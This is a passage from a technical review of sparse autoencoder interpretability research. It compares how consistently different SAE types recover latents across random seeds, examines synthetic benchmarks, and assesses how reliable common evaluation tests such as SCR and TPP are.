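Two SAEs can rank differently by average similarity and by the share of latents that pass the 0.7 threshold. Suppose every latent in one SAE has a similarity of 0.69 to its partner, and in another SAE half the latents have a similarity of 1 and half have 0.2. The first SAE has the higher average, 0.69 against 0.60, but none of its latents pass the threshold, while half of the second SAE's do.

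Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with reference SAEs of the same type trained on 500 million. For Qwen3-8B, the table shows the share of latents that matched the reference at three thresholds.

| Minimum cosine similarity | ReLU with L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 61.7% | 72.8% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.7 | 29.5% | 18.2% |

BatchTopK is ahead at the two lower thresholds and behind at the highest. On Pythia-160M, ReLU is ahead at all three, and its lead grows from 4 percentage points at 0.3 to 17 at 0.7. A strict threshold therefore favours L1 SAEs in these experiments. Since the runs may have started from the same weights, the figures are better evidence of the threshold's effect than of the seed's.

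Latents that never fire also lower the average, because their directions are unlikely to agree between runs and PW-MCC gives them the same weight as any other latent. Song and colleagues report that their L1 SAEs had many of these dead latents and their TopK SAEs had few. If 40% of latents were dead and matched only at the chance level of about 0.15, an average similarity of 0.7 among the rest would produce a PW-MCC of 0.48, close to the L1 result on Pythia. The low L1 score may therefore be partly due to dead latents rather than instability in the working ones.

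Another difference is that Paulo and Belrose compared SAE types at similar sparsity, while Song and colleagues used the most consistent setting for each type, so the SAEs they compared could differ in L0. On Pythia, those settings were the strongest L1 penalty and the smallest *k* for TopK (20) that Song and colleagues tried, so either type might have scored higher outside the range they tested.

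It is also unclear why Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs agreed so much better across seeds than those of Paulo and Belrose, which shared 42% of their latents on the same language model. The choice of metric explains only part of the gap. Song and colleagues' average of 0.82 and the published pair counts together imply that roughly 54% to 83% of their latents had a decoder similarity above 0.7. Also requiring the encoders to match would lower this share by an unknown amount.

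Width probably matters too, since Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had twice as many latents and agreement falls with width. Their SAEs were also trained on the output of an MLP layer instead of the residual stream. The amount of training data cannot explain the gap, because their SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Song and colleagues' SAEs, and longer training increased agreement in Paulo and Belrose's tests.

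Neither ranking shows that one type is more stable in general. A cleaner comparison would train both types on the same activations, at the same L0 and across a range of widths, and report the average similarity and the shared fraction for the latents that fire.

### Whether more data would help

Song and colleagues note that PW-MCC for BatchTopK was still rising when training ended, so longer training might increase it further. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues found that as training tokens increased from 5 to 50 million, the share of BatchTopK latents that matched the reference grew from 1% to 18% on Qwen3-8B and from 2% to 15% on Pythia-160M.

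It is less clear whether the improvement came from more varied data or from more training. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of optimisation steps the same for every amount of data and used each activation only once. These statements appear to conflict, because 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 batches at the fixed batch size of 2,048 that they report.

More data alone may not remove seed dependence, because it does not ensure that training reaches the best solution or that there is only one best solution. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs still differed greatly after training on 8 billion tokens, so if more data can remove the disagreement at that width, it would take much more than researchers normally use.

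### Stable directions with unstable activations

PW-MCC compares decoder directions, but researchers mostly interpret an SAE by looking at which latents fire. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore require both to agree. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data satisfy

$$\lVert D-D'\Pi^{\top}\rVert\le\epsilon_D,\qquad \lVert f(x)-\Pi f'(x)\rVert\le\epsilon_z$$

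for almost every input $x$. Here $D$ and $D'$ are the two dictionaries, $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$ are the codes, and $\Pi$ reorders the latents and may flip their signs. The definition sets no limit on the two errors, so in practice identifiability is a matter of degree. It also makes no reference to true features, which means that researchers can test it on any model.

Nelson and colleagues' first theorem shows that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Their proof uses a dictionary with four different directions in the same plane. Any point in the plane is a combination of the first two and also of the last two, so two encoders could use different pairs and have the same error and L0. They constructed this dictionary to be ambiguous, and the proof does not show that training produces one like it.

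Their second theorem gives conditions under which the codes do agree. The main one is that latents active on the same or different inputs should be close to perpendicular. Let $S$ be the set of latents that fire on at least one of two randomly chosen inputs. For any code $z$ that uses only these latents, the condition is

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

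If $\delta$ is 0, the latents in $S$ are exactly perpendicular. Classical theory requires this of every possible small set of latents, which is impractical to check in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only of the sets that occur in the data. If reconstruction error is also low and the codes are varied enough, two runs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes. While translating the proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, the researchers found after the paper's acceptance that one of their assumptions about the codes' variety was too weak. They strengthened it and kept the conclusion.

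They then made three changes to a TopK SAE:

- AbsTopK keeps the *k* values that are largest in size, including negative ones, so one latent can represent a direction and its opposite.
- A penalty during training pushes latents that are active together, or nearly so, towards being perpendicular.
- A multi-step encoder revises its code five times instead of computing it once.

The identifiable SAE (iSAE) uses AbsTopK and the penalty, and iSAE-ME adds the multi-step encoder. On one artificial dataset with 4,096 features, dictionary similarity (the same measure as PW-MCC) was 0.61 for TopK, 0.94 for AbsTopK and above 0.99 for iSAE-ME. The features in this data could have negative strengths, which an ordinary TopK latent cannot represent. Song and colleagues' proof also assumes an encoder that keeps negative values.

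The results were weaker on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, where the SAEs had 4,096 latents and *k* = 40 and were trained on 512 million tokens. Code overlap is the number of matched latents that fire in both runs divided by the number that fire in either.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
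| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The TopK result supports Song and colleagues' figure of about 0.8 for dictionaries, but that figure does not measure how often matched latents are active together. With 40 latents active in each run, an overlap of 0.40 means that only about 23 have a partner that is also active in the other run. The two SAEs would therefore often give substantially different explanations of the same activation.

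No version improved every measure. AbsTopK had the most stable dictionary and codes but reconstructed slightly worse than TopK, and adding the penalty reduced its code overlap. The multi-step encoder reconstructed best but scored slightly lower than TopK on both agreement measures in the table. Nelson and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining instability comes from optimisation, though they also say 4,096 latents may be too few.

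### Agreement on the wrong features

Two runs that both find the true features must agree, but runs can also agree on a mistake if the training loss favours it. Absorption is one such mistake. Nelson and colleagues' second theorem assumes that any two latents can be activated by separate inputs that have no active latents in common. A dictionary without absorption violates this for "short" and "starts with S", because every input that activates "short" also activates "starts with S" and so shares that latent with every other S word. With full absorption, the "short" latent activates without the general one, so the assumption can hold. The theorem can therefore apply to a dictionary with full absorption, but not to the dictionary without absorption that researchers want.

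Too low an L0 could have the same effect, because in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models it made the loss favour latents that mix correlated features. Runs that minimised this loss well could all learn the same wrong latents and still have a high PW-MCC. PW-MCC followed GT-MCC in Song and colleagues' basic test, but that test could not detect this problem. It chose the features in each input at random, without the hierarchies or correlations that cause absorption and hedging, so the loss had little tendency to favour a wrong dictionary.

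## What the unstable latents represent

PW-MCC measures how similar two dictionaries are on average, but doesn't show what their unmatched latents represent. When a latent has no counterpart in another run, the second SAE may have failed to capture what the latent represents, or it may cover the same part of activation space with different latents. In June 2026, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues at T-Tech tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained enough SAEs to estimate how often each latent reappears across runs.

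### Reappearance probability

The method takes one SAE as an anchor and compares it with $N$ others that started from different random weights. A latent reappears in another SAE if any decoder direction there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Its reappearance probability is the share of the other SAEs in which this happens:

$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\,\cos\big(d_i,\,d_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\},$$

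where $\mathbf 1$ counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Latents that reappear in at most 5% of the other SAEs are unstable, and those that reappear in at least 95% are stable.

The main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64. All were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. A latent is unstable if at most four of the other 95 SAEs contain it, and stable if at least 91 do.

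The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Around 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% were neither, although Gerasimov and colleagues describe two separate groups with relatively few latents in the middle. More than a thousand of the latents in neither group had a reappearance probability between 0.90 and 0.95, just below the upper cut-off. The size of each group therefore depends on the cut-offs, although the main trends held when the researchers changed them.

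The rule also ignores encoders, so two matched latents could fire on different inputs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked this on Pythia-70M. For latents that passed the 0.7 rule in all their runs, the median correlation between a latent's activations and its partner's was 0.90. The correlation with the second-best match was close to zero. Results in vision models are more mixed. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removing either latent had nearly the same effect in only 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the setting, but the matched pairs included poor matches that the 0.7 rule would reject.

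### What they respond to

Unstable latents in GPT-2 fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tend to respond to spelling. Their automated explanations typically involve letter sequences such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of words, whereas typical stable latents respond to reflexive pronouns or to the phrase "so as to".

Gerasimov and colleagues counted keywords in the explanations that predicted a latent's activity reasonably well.

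| Word in the explanation | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

The difference is large enough that GPT-5, given 100 labelled explanations, sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy. It received no other information about the latents and no description of what the labels meant.

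Spelling is still an unreliable sign of instability in an individual latent. The word "substring" appears in the explanations of roughly 740 stable latents and 400 unstable ones, because the table covers far more stable latents (6,547) than unstable ones (1,020).

### How much the SAE depends on them

To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues set random samples of each to zero and measured the damage. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. At the average firing rates of 0.18% for unstable latents and 0.44% for stable ones, this removes about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group, which if anything biases the comparison towards finding an effect in that group.

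Removing unstable latents hardly changed the explained variance, whereas removing far fewer stable ones lowered it substantially. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2's next-token predictions when they put the reconstructions back into the model. Removing latents also reduces a reconstruction's norm, which could itself harm the predictions, so they repeated the tests with every reconstruction rescaled to its original norm.

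If unstable latents contribute so little, an SAE might not need them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates with the 0.7 rule, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE initialized with the least reproducible directions did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same brief training.

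The pooled SAE was also competitive on SAEBench. Its score for detecting concepts with a single latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and its automated interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Its scores fell slightly on two tests where latents are switched off to remove a concept, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

The pooled dictionary still includes some less stable latents. One run has only about 8,500 stable latents, and in the plotted example the chosen directions had reappearance probabilities as low as about 0.3. Some latents then drifted towards less reproducible directions during the brief training. These directions apparently help reconstruction, even if no single one is essential. The result also required training several SAEs first, so it does not show that a single run could be equally stable without a trade-off.

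### When instability appears

Gerasimov and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK, a variant of TopK, trains one dictionary to work at several values of *k*.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
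| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed less accurately than TopK SAEs at a similar L0. Their stability agrees with Paulo and Belrose's ranking but conflicts with Song and colleagues', in which L1 SAEs were the least consistent. The SAE types ranked in the same order at every cosine threshold tested, so the choice of threshold does not explain the conflict in this case.

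The reported trade-off between stability and reconstruction does not seem to be strict. At an explained variance of 0.902, JumpReLU had a third as many unstable latents as TopK, with a slightly higher L0.

Raising *k* from 32 to 80 in TopK SAEs more than doubled the share of unstable latents. Lim and colleagues saw the same trend on Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in each of two other runs. About 64% of latents were stable at *k* = 64, 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Most latents never fired at *k* = 256, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. Some of the agreement at low *k* could be on latents that mix correlated features, so a low *k* is not necessarily better.

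Instability also varied widely between models and layers, so the main experiment's 10% describes only one layer of a small, old model. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10, and in Gemma-2-2B it was 4% or less at all three layers tested. Width had no consistent effect. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

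As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly. This is the best evidence so far that more data alone does not remove seed dependence, at least for this type of SAE.

A control experiment repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared over a wide range of cosine thresholds, even though automated explanations of the latents could still score well. Stable latents therefore depend on something GPT-2 learned, not just on how the SAEs were trained.

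### A subspace that recurs

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents represent real structure for which SAEs have no fixed set of axes, although the masking results could mean that these latents are mostly noise. Individual unstable latents rarely reappear in another run, but together they span much the same subspace in every run.

To measure how many dimensions a set of latents occupies, they used the effective rank. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular axes for the set and gives each a value $\sigma_k$ for how far the directions extend along it. With $q_k=\sigma_k/\sum_j\sigma_j$, the effective rank is

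$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k\log q_k\Big).$$

The effective rank of a set of directions is $r$ if they extend equally along $r$ axes and not at all along the others. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 81% for stable ones. With a stricter cut-off of 1%, the figure for unstable latents fell to 59%.

The test across seeds takes the $r$ most important axes of the unstable latents in one SAE and measures how much of the unstable latents in another SAE lies within them. If $P_a$ keeps only the part of a vector along those axes, and the columns of $X_s$ are the other SAE's unstable decoder directions, the captured share is

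$$\frac{\lVert P_a X_s\rVert^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert^2}.$$

The axes from one seed captured the other seed's unstable latents almost as well as that seed's own axes did. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE worked nearly as well in another. Its F1 score was 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the cut-off. If a tenth of the latents were unstable, labelling every latent unstable would give an F1 score of about 0.18.

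These results show that unstable latents occupy a recognisable region of activation space, which would be surprising if they were random. But the region is large, with an effective rank of 65%, or about 500 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would already contain 65% of an average vector's squared length. Because the analysis pools all unstable latents, it also cannot show whether they form many small groups, each with its own subspace, or one broad region without finer structure. Only small groups would make the explanation specific enough to identify which latents in one run replace a given latent in another.

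### Why a plane has no preferred axes

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to test whether a shared subspace is enough to make latents unstable. Their main example has 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty have unrelated directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each input is the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly, and their latents nearly always reappeared across seeds. The latents for the 20 features in the plane matched the true directions poorly and reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

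A plane is difficult because an SAE can turn its axes without losing accuracy. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular directions of length one, and turn both through an angle $\theta$:

$$u'=\cos\theta\,u+\sin\theta\,v,\qquad v'=-\sin\theta\,u+\cos\theta\,v.$$

Any point $au+bv$ in the plane is then also

$$(a\cos\theta+b\sin\theta)\,u'+(b\cos\theta-a\sin\theta)\,v'.$$

Both descriptions are exact for every $\theta$, so the reconstruction error is the same whichever pair of axes is used. Latents cannot be negative, so a real SAE needs at least three directions to cover a whole plane, but these can be rotated in the same way. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) classes this freedom to rotate as an approximate symmetry within a group of latents that fire together. Reordering or rescaling latents, by contrast, is an exact symmetry.

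Sparsity normally fixes the axes. If $u$ and $v$ were the only two features in the plane, rotating the axes away from them would require two active latents for an input that contains only $u$. With 20 features in the plane, sparsity constrains the axes much less. If the features are evenly spaced, neighbours are 18° apart. A latent halfway between two neighbours is 9° from each, and using it alone to represent either one leaves out only about 2.4% of that feature's squared length.

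Turning the axes cannot explain all of the instability in this example. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so four evenly spaced latents in the plane would match every direction in it. If most of the 20 latents lay in the plane, nearly all of them should reappear. A reappearance probability of 0.25 implies that many of them point partly out of it. Perhaps a few latents are enough to cover the plane, and the others learn something that varies with the seed.

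Rotation matters more in larger subspaces. By a rough calculation, two random directions in ten dimensions have a less than 1% chance of passing the 0.7 rule, so a latent would have only about a 15% chance of matching at least one of 20 random directions. Two SAEs could therefore span the same subspace but have few latents in common.

In the artificial data, unstable latents combined with the SAE's reconstruction error can also contain information about features that no latent matches. The researchers took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired and added the reconstruction error to that latent's direction. They then grouped the resulting vectors into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the original latents were. The method is useful only as a diagnostic, because it requires knowing the number of features in advance and because putting the new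 directions into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts, like the ring of months in Mistral-7B, need more than one direction. They call the curved, low-dimensional shape along which a concept varies a "manifold", and they found such shapes for ages, temperatures, days and colours at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one weekday to the average for the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

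An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and their activation strengths encode a point's position on it. In the second, tiling, each latent covers only part of the manifold. These parts may hardly overlap ("shattering"), or many redundant latents may fire at each point ("dilution").

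On artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes, TopK SAEs came closest to capture at an intermediate *k* and moved into dilution as *k* rose. On Llama, none of the five types of SAE achieved compact capture, because they needed many more latents than a manifold has dimensions. Most SAEs represented calendar years with some latents for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

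Bhalla and colleagues conclude that seeds should be expected to disagree, because several bases or tilings can represent the same manifold equally well. They infer this from the geometry rather than measuring it. For a flat ring, the 0.7 rule is too loose for such disagreement to matter. Suppose one SAE has seven evenly spaced latents for the weekdays, about 51° apart, and another has the same arrangement shifted by half a step. Each latent is then 26° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.90, so all seven would count as reappearing. Unstable latents would require a manifold that curves through more dimensions, or runs that divide it on different principles, as with digits and decades.

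They also found that decoder similarity is a poor guide to which latents belong to the same manifold, since latents for distant parts of it can point in unrelated directions. Firing patterns worked better. Latents that tile a manifold tend not to fire together, whereas latents that capture it do. A statistical model of these dependencies correctly grouped the latents for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. The recurring subspace in GPT-2 was identified from decoder directions alone, so a similar analysis of firing patterns might reveal smaller groups within it.

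### Tests of the subspace explanation

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours reappear more often across seeds. They had expected the opposite, because latents in a crowded region might be interchangeable. They measured crowding as a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. On Pythia-70M, ranking latents by crowding alone placed a random stable latent above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency.

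The most crowded latents also had the partners whose activations agreed best with their own, with a median correlation of 0.95. Crowding therefore seems to mark concepts that every run represents in detail, rather than just making matches easier by putting more directions nearby. The unstable latents could still share a subspace, but they are not simply the ones in the densest parts of the dictionary.

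Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a shared subspace around individual latents from sparse autoencoders trained on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. They studied five latents that had poor matches in other seeds, with average similarities of 0.21 to 0.41. Four fire on sites where a protein binds zinc, and the fifth fires on one amino acid in a short sequence found in enzymes called kinases. They confirmed these meanings using protein databases and the protein sequences.

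For each of the five, they collected from every SAE up to eight latents whose firing correlated with it, and compared the subspaces that these groups span. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between seeds was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for latents that detect a particular amino acid. They therefore found no evidence that other runs represent these concepts with different axes in the same subspace. Five latents and one method of grouping are too few to settle the question, and the SAEs were unusual in having 256 of 2,048 latents active at once. The synthetic model shows only that a shared subspace can make latents unstable, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every case, so these five may be exceptions. They are also a reason not to discard unstable latents as unimportant, since keeping only latents with an average similarity of at least 0.5 would have removed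 all five.

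## Tests on synthetic data and the reliability of the metrics

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so most of the evidence that SAEs distort them is indirect. Researchers infer absorption from linear probes, and hedging from how existing latents change when an SAE gains new ones. Seed dependence is easier to establish because it only requires comparing two dictionaries, but the comparison does not show whether either is right. In 2026, several researchers tested the methods themselves, using artificial data with known features or checking whether good SAEs score higher than bad ones on the usual metrics.

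### A larger synthetic model

The toy models used to study absorption and hedging have 50 features or fewer and usually include only one complication. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to combine hierarchy, correlation and superposition on a larger scale. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and generates each artificial activation in four steps.

1. Draw a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between features. A feature is provisionally present if its number exceeds its own cut-off. The cut-offs make the most common feature appear on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%.
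2. Apply the hierarchy. There are 128 trees, each with three levels of children below the root and four children per parent, which together contain 10,880 features. Remove any child whose parent is absent. If several children of one parent remain, keep one at random.
3. Give each remaining feature a strength, usually between 4 and 5, and scale a child's strength with its parent's.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add the results, plus a constant offset.

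The feature directions are random and are then briefly adjusted to push them apart. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each. Matryoshka SAEs detected the features best and had the most accurate decoder directions, but reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly to each other and ranked in the middle on both feature recovery and reconstruction. SAEBench's tests on language models found the same pattern, the same trade-off between precision and recall when L0 changes, and the same advantage of linear probes over single latents. This agreement is encouraging, although an artificial model can reproduce known patterns for the wrong reasons.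 Its creators say they do not know how to set the number of features or the strength of the hierarchy to match a real model.

No SAE recovers every feature in SynthSAEBench, even though each feature is a single direction. SAEs are often defended on the grounds that language models may not represent every concept this way, but that cannot explain failures on this benchmark. The result makes it more plausible that absorption and hedging come from SAE training rather than from how language models represent concepts, though it does not show how much each contributes. The benchmark records exactly when each parent and child feature is present, so it could measure absorption without probes, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report no absorption rate. They suspect that hierarchy and superposition matter more than the extra correlations, which had small effects.

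For most SAE types, scores barely differed across five seeds. Average scores are a poor measure of seed dependence, because two dictionaries can be equally good on average and still contain different latents.

### Matching Pursuit and better reconstruction from worse latents

The fifth type, the Matching Pursuit SAE, chooses its latents one at a time, whereas an ordinary encoder chooses them all at once. At each of *k* steps, it finds the decoder direction that best matches what is left of the activation and subtracts that latent's contribution.

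Of the five SAE types, Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but did poorly at detecting features and matching their directions. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and the other SAEs then reconstructed less accurately, as expected. Matching Pursuit SAEs instead reconstructed more accurately, but their latents matched the true features less well.

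A rough calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose the unexplained part of an activation and the 4,096 latents all point in random directions. The latent that best matches the unexplained part will have a cosine similarity with it of about 0.23 in 256 dimensions and 0.09 in 1,536. Subtracting the component along that latent removes about 5% of the remaining squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. Choosing latents one by one can therefore reduce the error when there are many latents relative to dimensions, even if the chosen latents are unrelated to the features present.

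Like the toy models with too low an L0, this is a case where comparing SAEs by reconstruction error would favour the wrong dictionary.

### SAEs that recover almost nothing

Two other synthetic experiments had much worse results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, and only three features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. These three types still explained about 67% of the variance.

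When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types 7–9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The features occurred independently, so neither hierarchy nor correlation can explain the failure. The result fits the finding that rare latents are the least likely to reappear in a run with a different seed. If training recovers only the common features, the rest of the dictionary may depend on the initialization.

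Plascencia trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on parent and child features, and they neither recovered the full dictionary nor merged the features. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions. Researchers usually measure the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest latent. The median was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.34 for random directions by a rough calculation. The latents had learned something about the features, but most matched none of them closely, an outcome Plascencia calls diffuse.

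Doubling the training time at the best setting with 256 latents raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the usual small batches of data, produced no full recoveries or merges either. A wider dictionary helped more. At one setting, going from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of features with a close match from 0.1% to 3.6%.

These results conflict with those from the toy models, which clearly showed absorption, but the data differ in several ways. The similarities in the last two rows of the table are rough calculations.

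| Data | Features | Dimensions | Present at once | Similarity to nearest feature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-feature toy model | 4 | 50 | 0.4 | 0 | Clear absorption |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.15 | Partial recovery |
| *Sanity Checks*, unequal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.37 | 7–43% recovered |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4–8 | 0.37 | Under 5% closely matched |

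Diffuse latents appeared where the features were crowded, and absorption appeared where they were few and perpendicular. Crowding cannot fully explain this, because TopK recovered nearly every feature in one crowded setting. It is also unclear which row is closest to a language model. If the estimate for Gemma-2-2B is right, real features are less crowded than those in the last two rows.

Absorption was also unlikely to appear in Plascencia's experiment because each child was present on only about 0.1% of inputs, against 5% in the four-feature model. Absorbing one parent reduces the sparsity penalty in proportion to this frequency, so the reduction would have been about fifty times smaller. Plascencia also notes that adding more parent-child pairs made the children rarer.

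The definition of a merge was also strict. A latent counted as matching a feature if its direction was within about 18° of the feature's, but as a merge only if it lay within about 3° of the plane containing two features. A latent that mostly combined a parent and its child, with some interference from other features, would not count as a merge. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against absorption in language models, where researchers have observed it directly.

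### Two tests that switch latents off

When the true features are unknown, researchers rely on tests such as those in SAEBench. Two of these tests turn off latents and measure the effect on linear probes.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose the aim is to detect a person's profession from a short biography, but all the training examples are of male professors and female nurses. The probe can succeed by detecting gender. The test then finds the *N* latents whose average activation differs most between men and women, sets them to zero, and measures accuracy on balanced data:

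$$\text{SCR}=\frac{a_{\text{after}}-a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{unbiased}}-a_{\text{before}}}.$$

$a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are the biased probe's accuracy before and after the change, and $a_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If these are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.90, the score is 0.2. A high score is supposed to mean that a few latents contain the information about gender and little else.

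Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes of the same kind, such as four professions, with a probe for each. It finds the *N* latents that affect one probe most and sets them to zero. The score for that profession is the drop in its probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three, and the overall score is the average across professions. If accuracy falls by 0.10 for nurses and by 0.02 on average for the others, the score for nurses is 0.08.

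In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin audited these tests and four others. He first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the test's random seed. The last column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise. This threshold is about 3.93 times the standard deviation, and the value for TPP is calculated from that rule.

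| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP with ten latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. These values account only for noise in the test, so a comparison between two SAE designs also has to account for variation between training seeds.

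Chanin then tracked four SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents switched off, both SCR and TPP fell as training continued, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With the standard ten latents switched off, SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs.

The third check used 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. For each test, Chanin calculated the rank correlation between its scores and two measures of true quality. GT-MCC measures how well decoder directions match the features, and GT-F1 measures how well latents detect them.

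| Test | Latents used | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for combinations of features | 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Probing for combinations of features | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

SCR also scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs higher than a perfect SAE built from the true features. Its correlation with GT-MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the settings of the synthetic data, so even the result for ten latents is not robust. He recommends against using SCR or TPP.

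With ten latents, TPP's correlation with GT-MCC was +0.42 for features too rare to have their own latents, but −0.03 for features the SAE was expected to represent. This odd result may be related to hedging, because an SAE can respond to a feature that has no latent of its own only through latents that mainly represent other things. Chanin suggests that TPP may be tracking this mixing, but the pattern varied a lot on other versions of the data.

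### What the more reliable tests can miss

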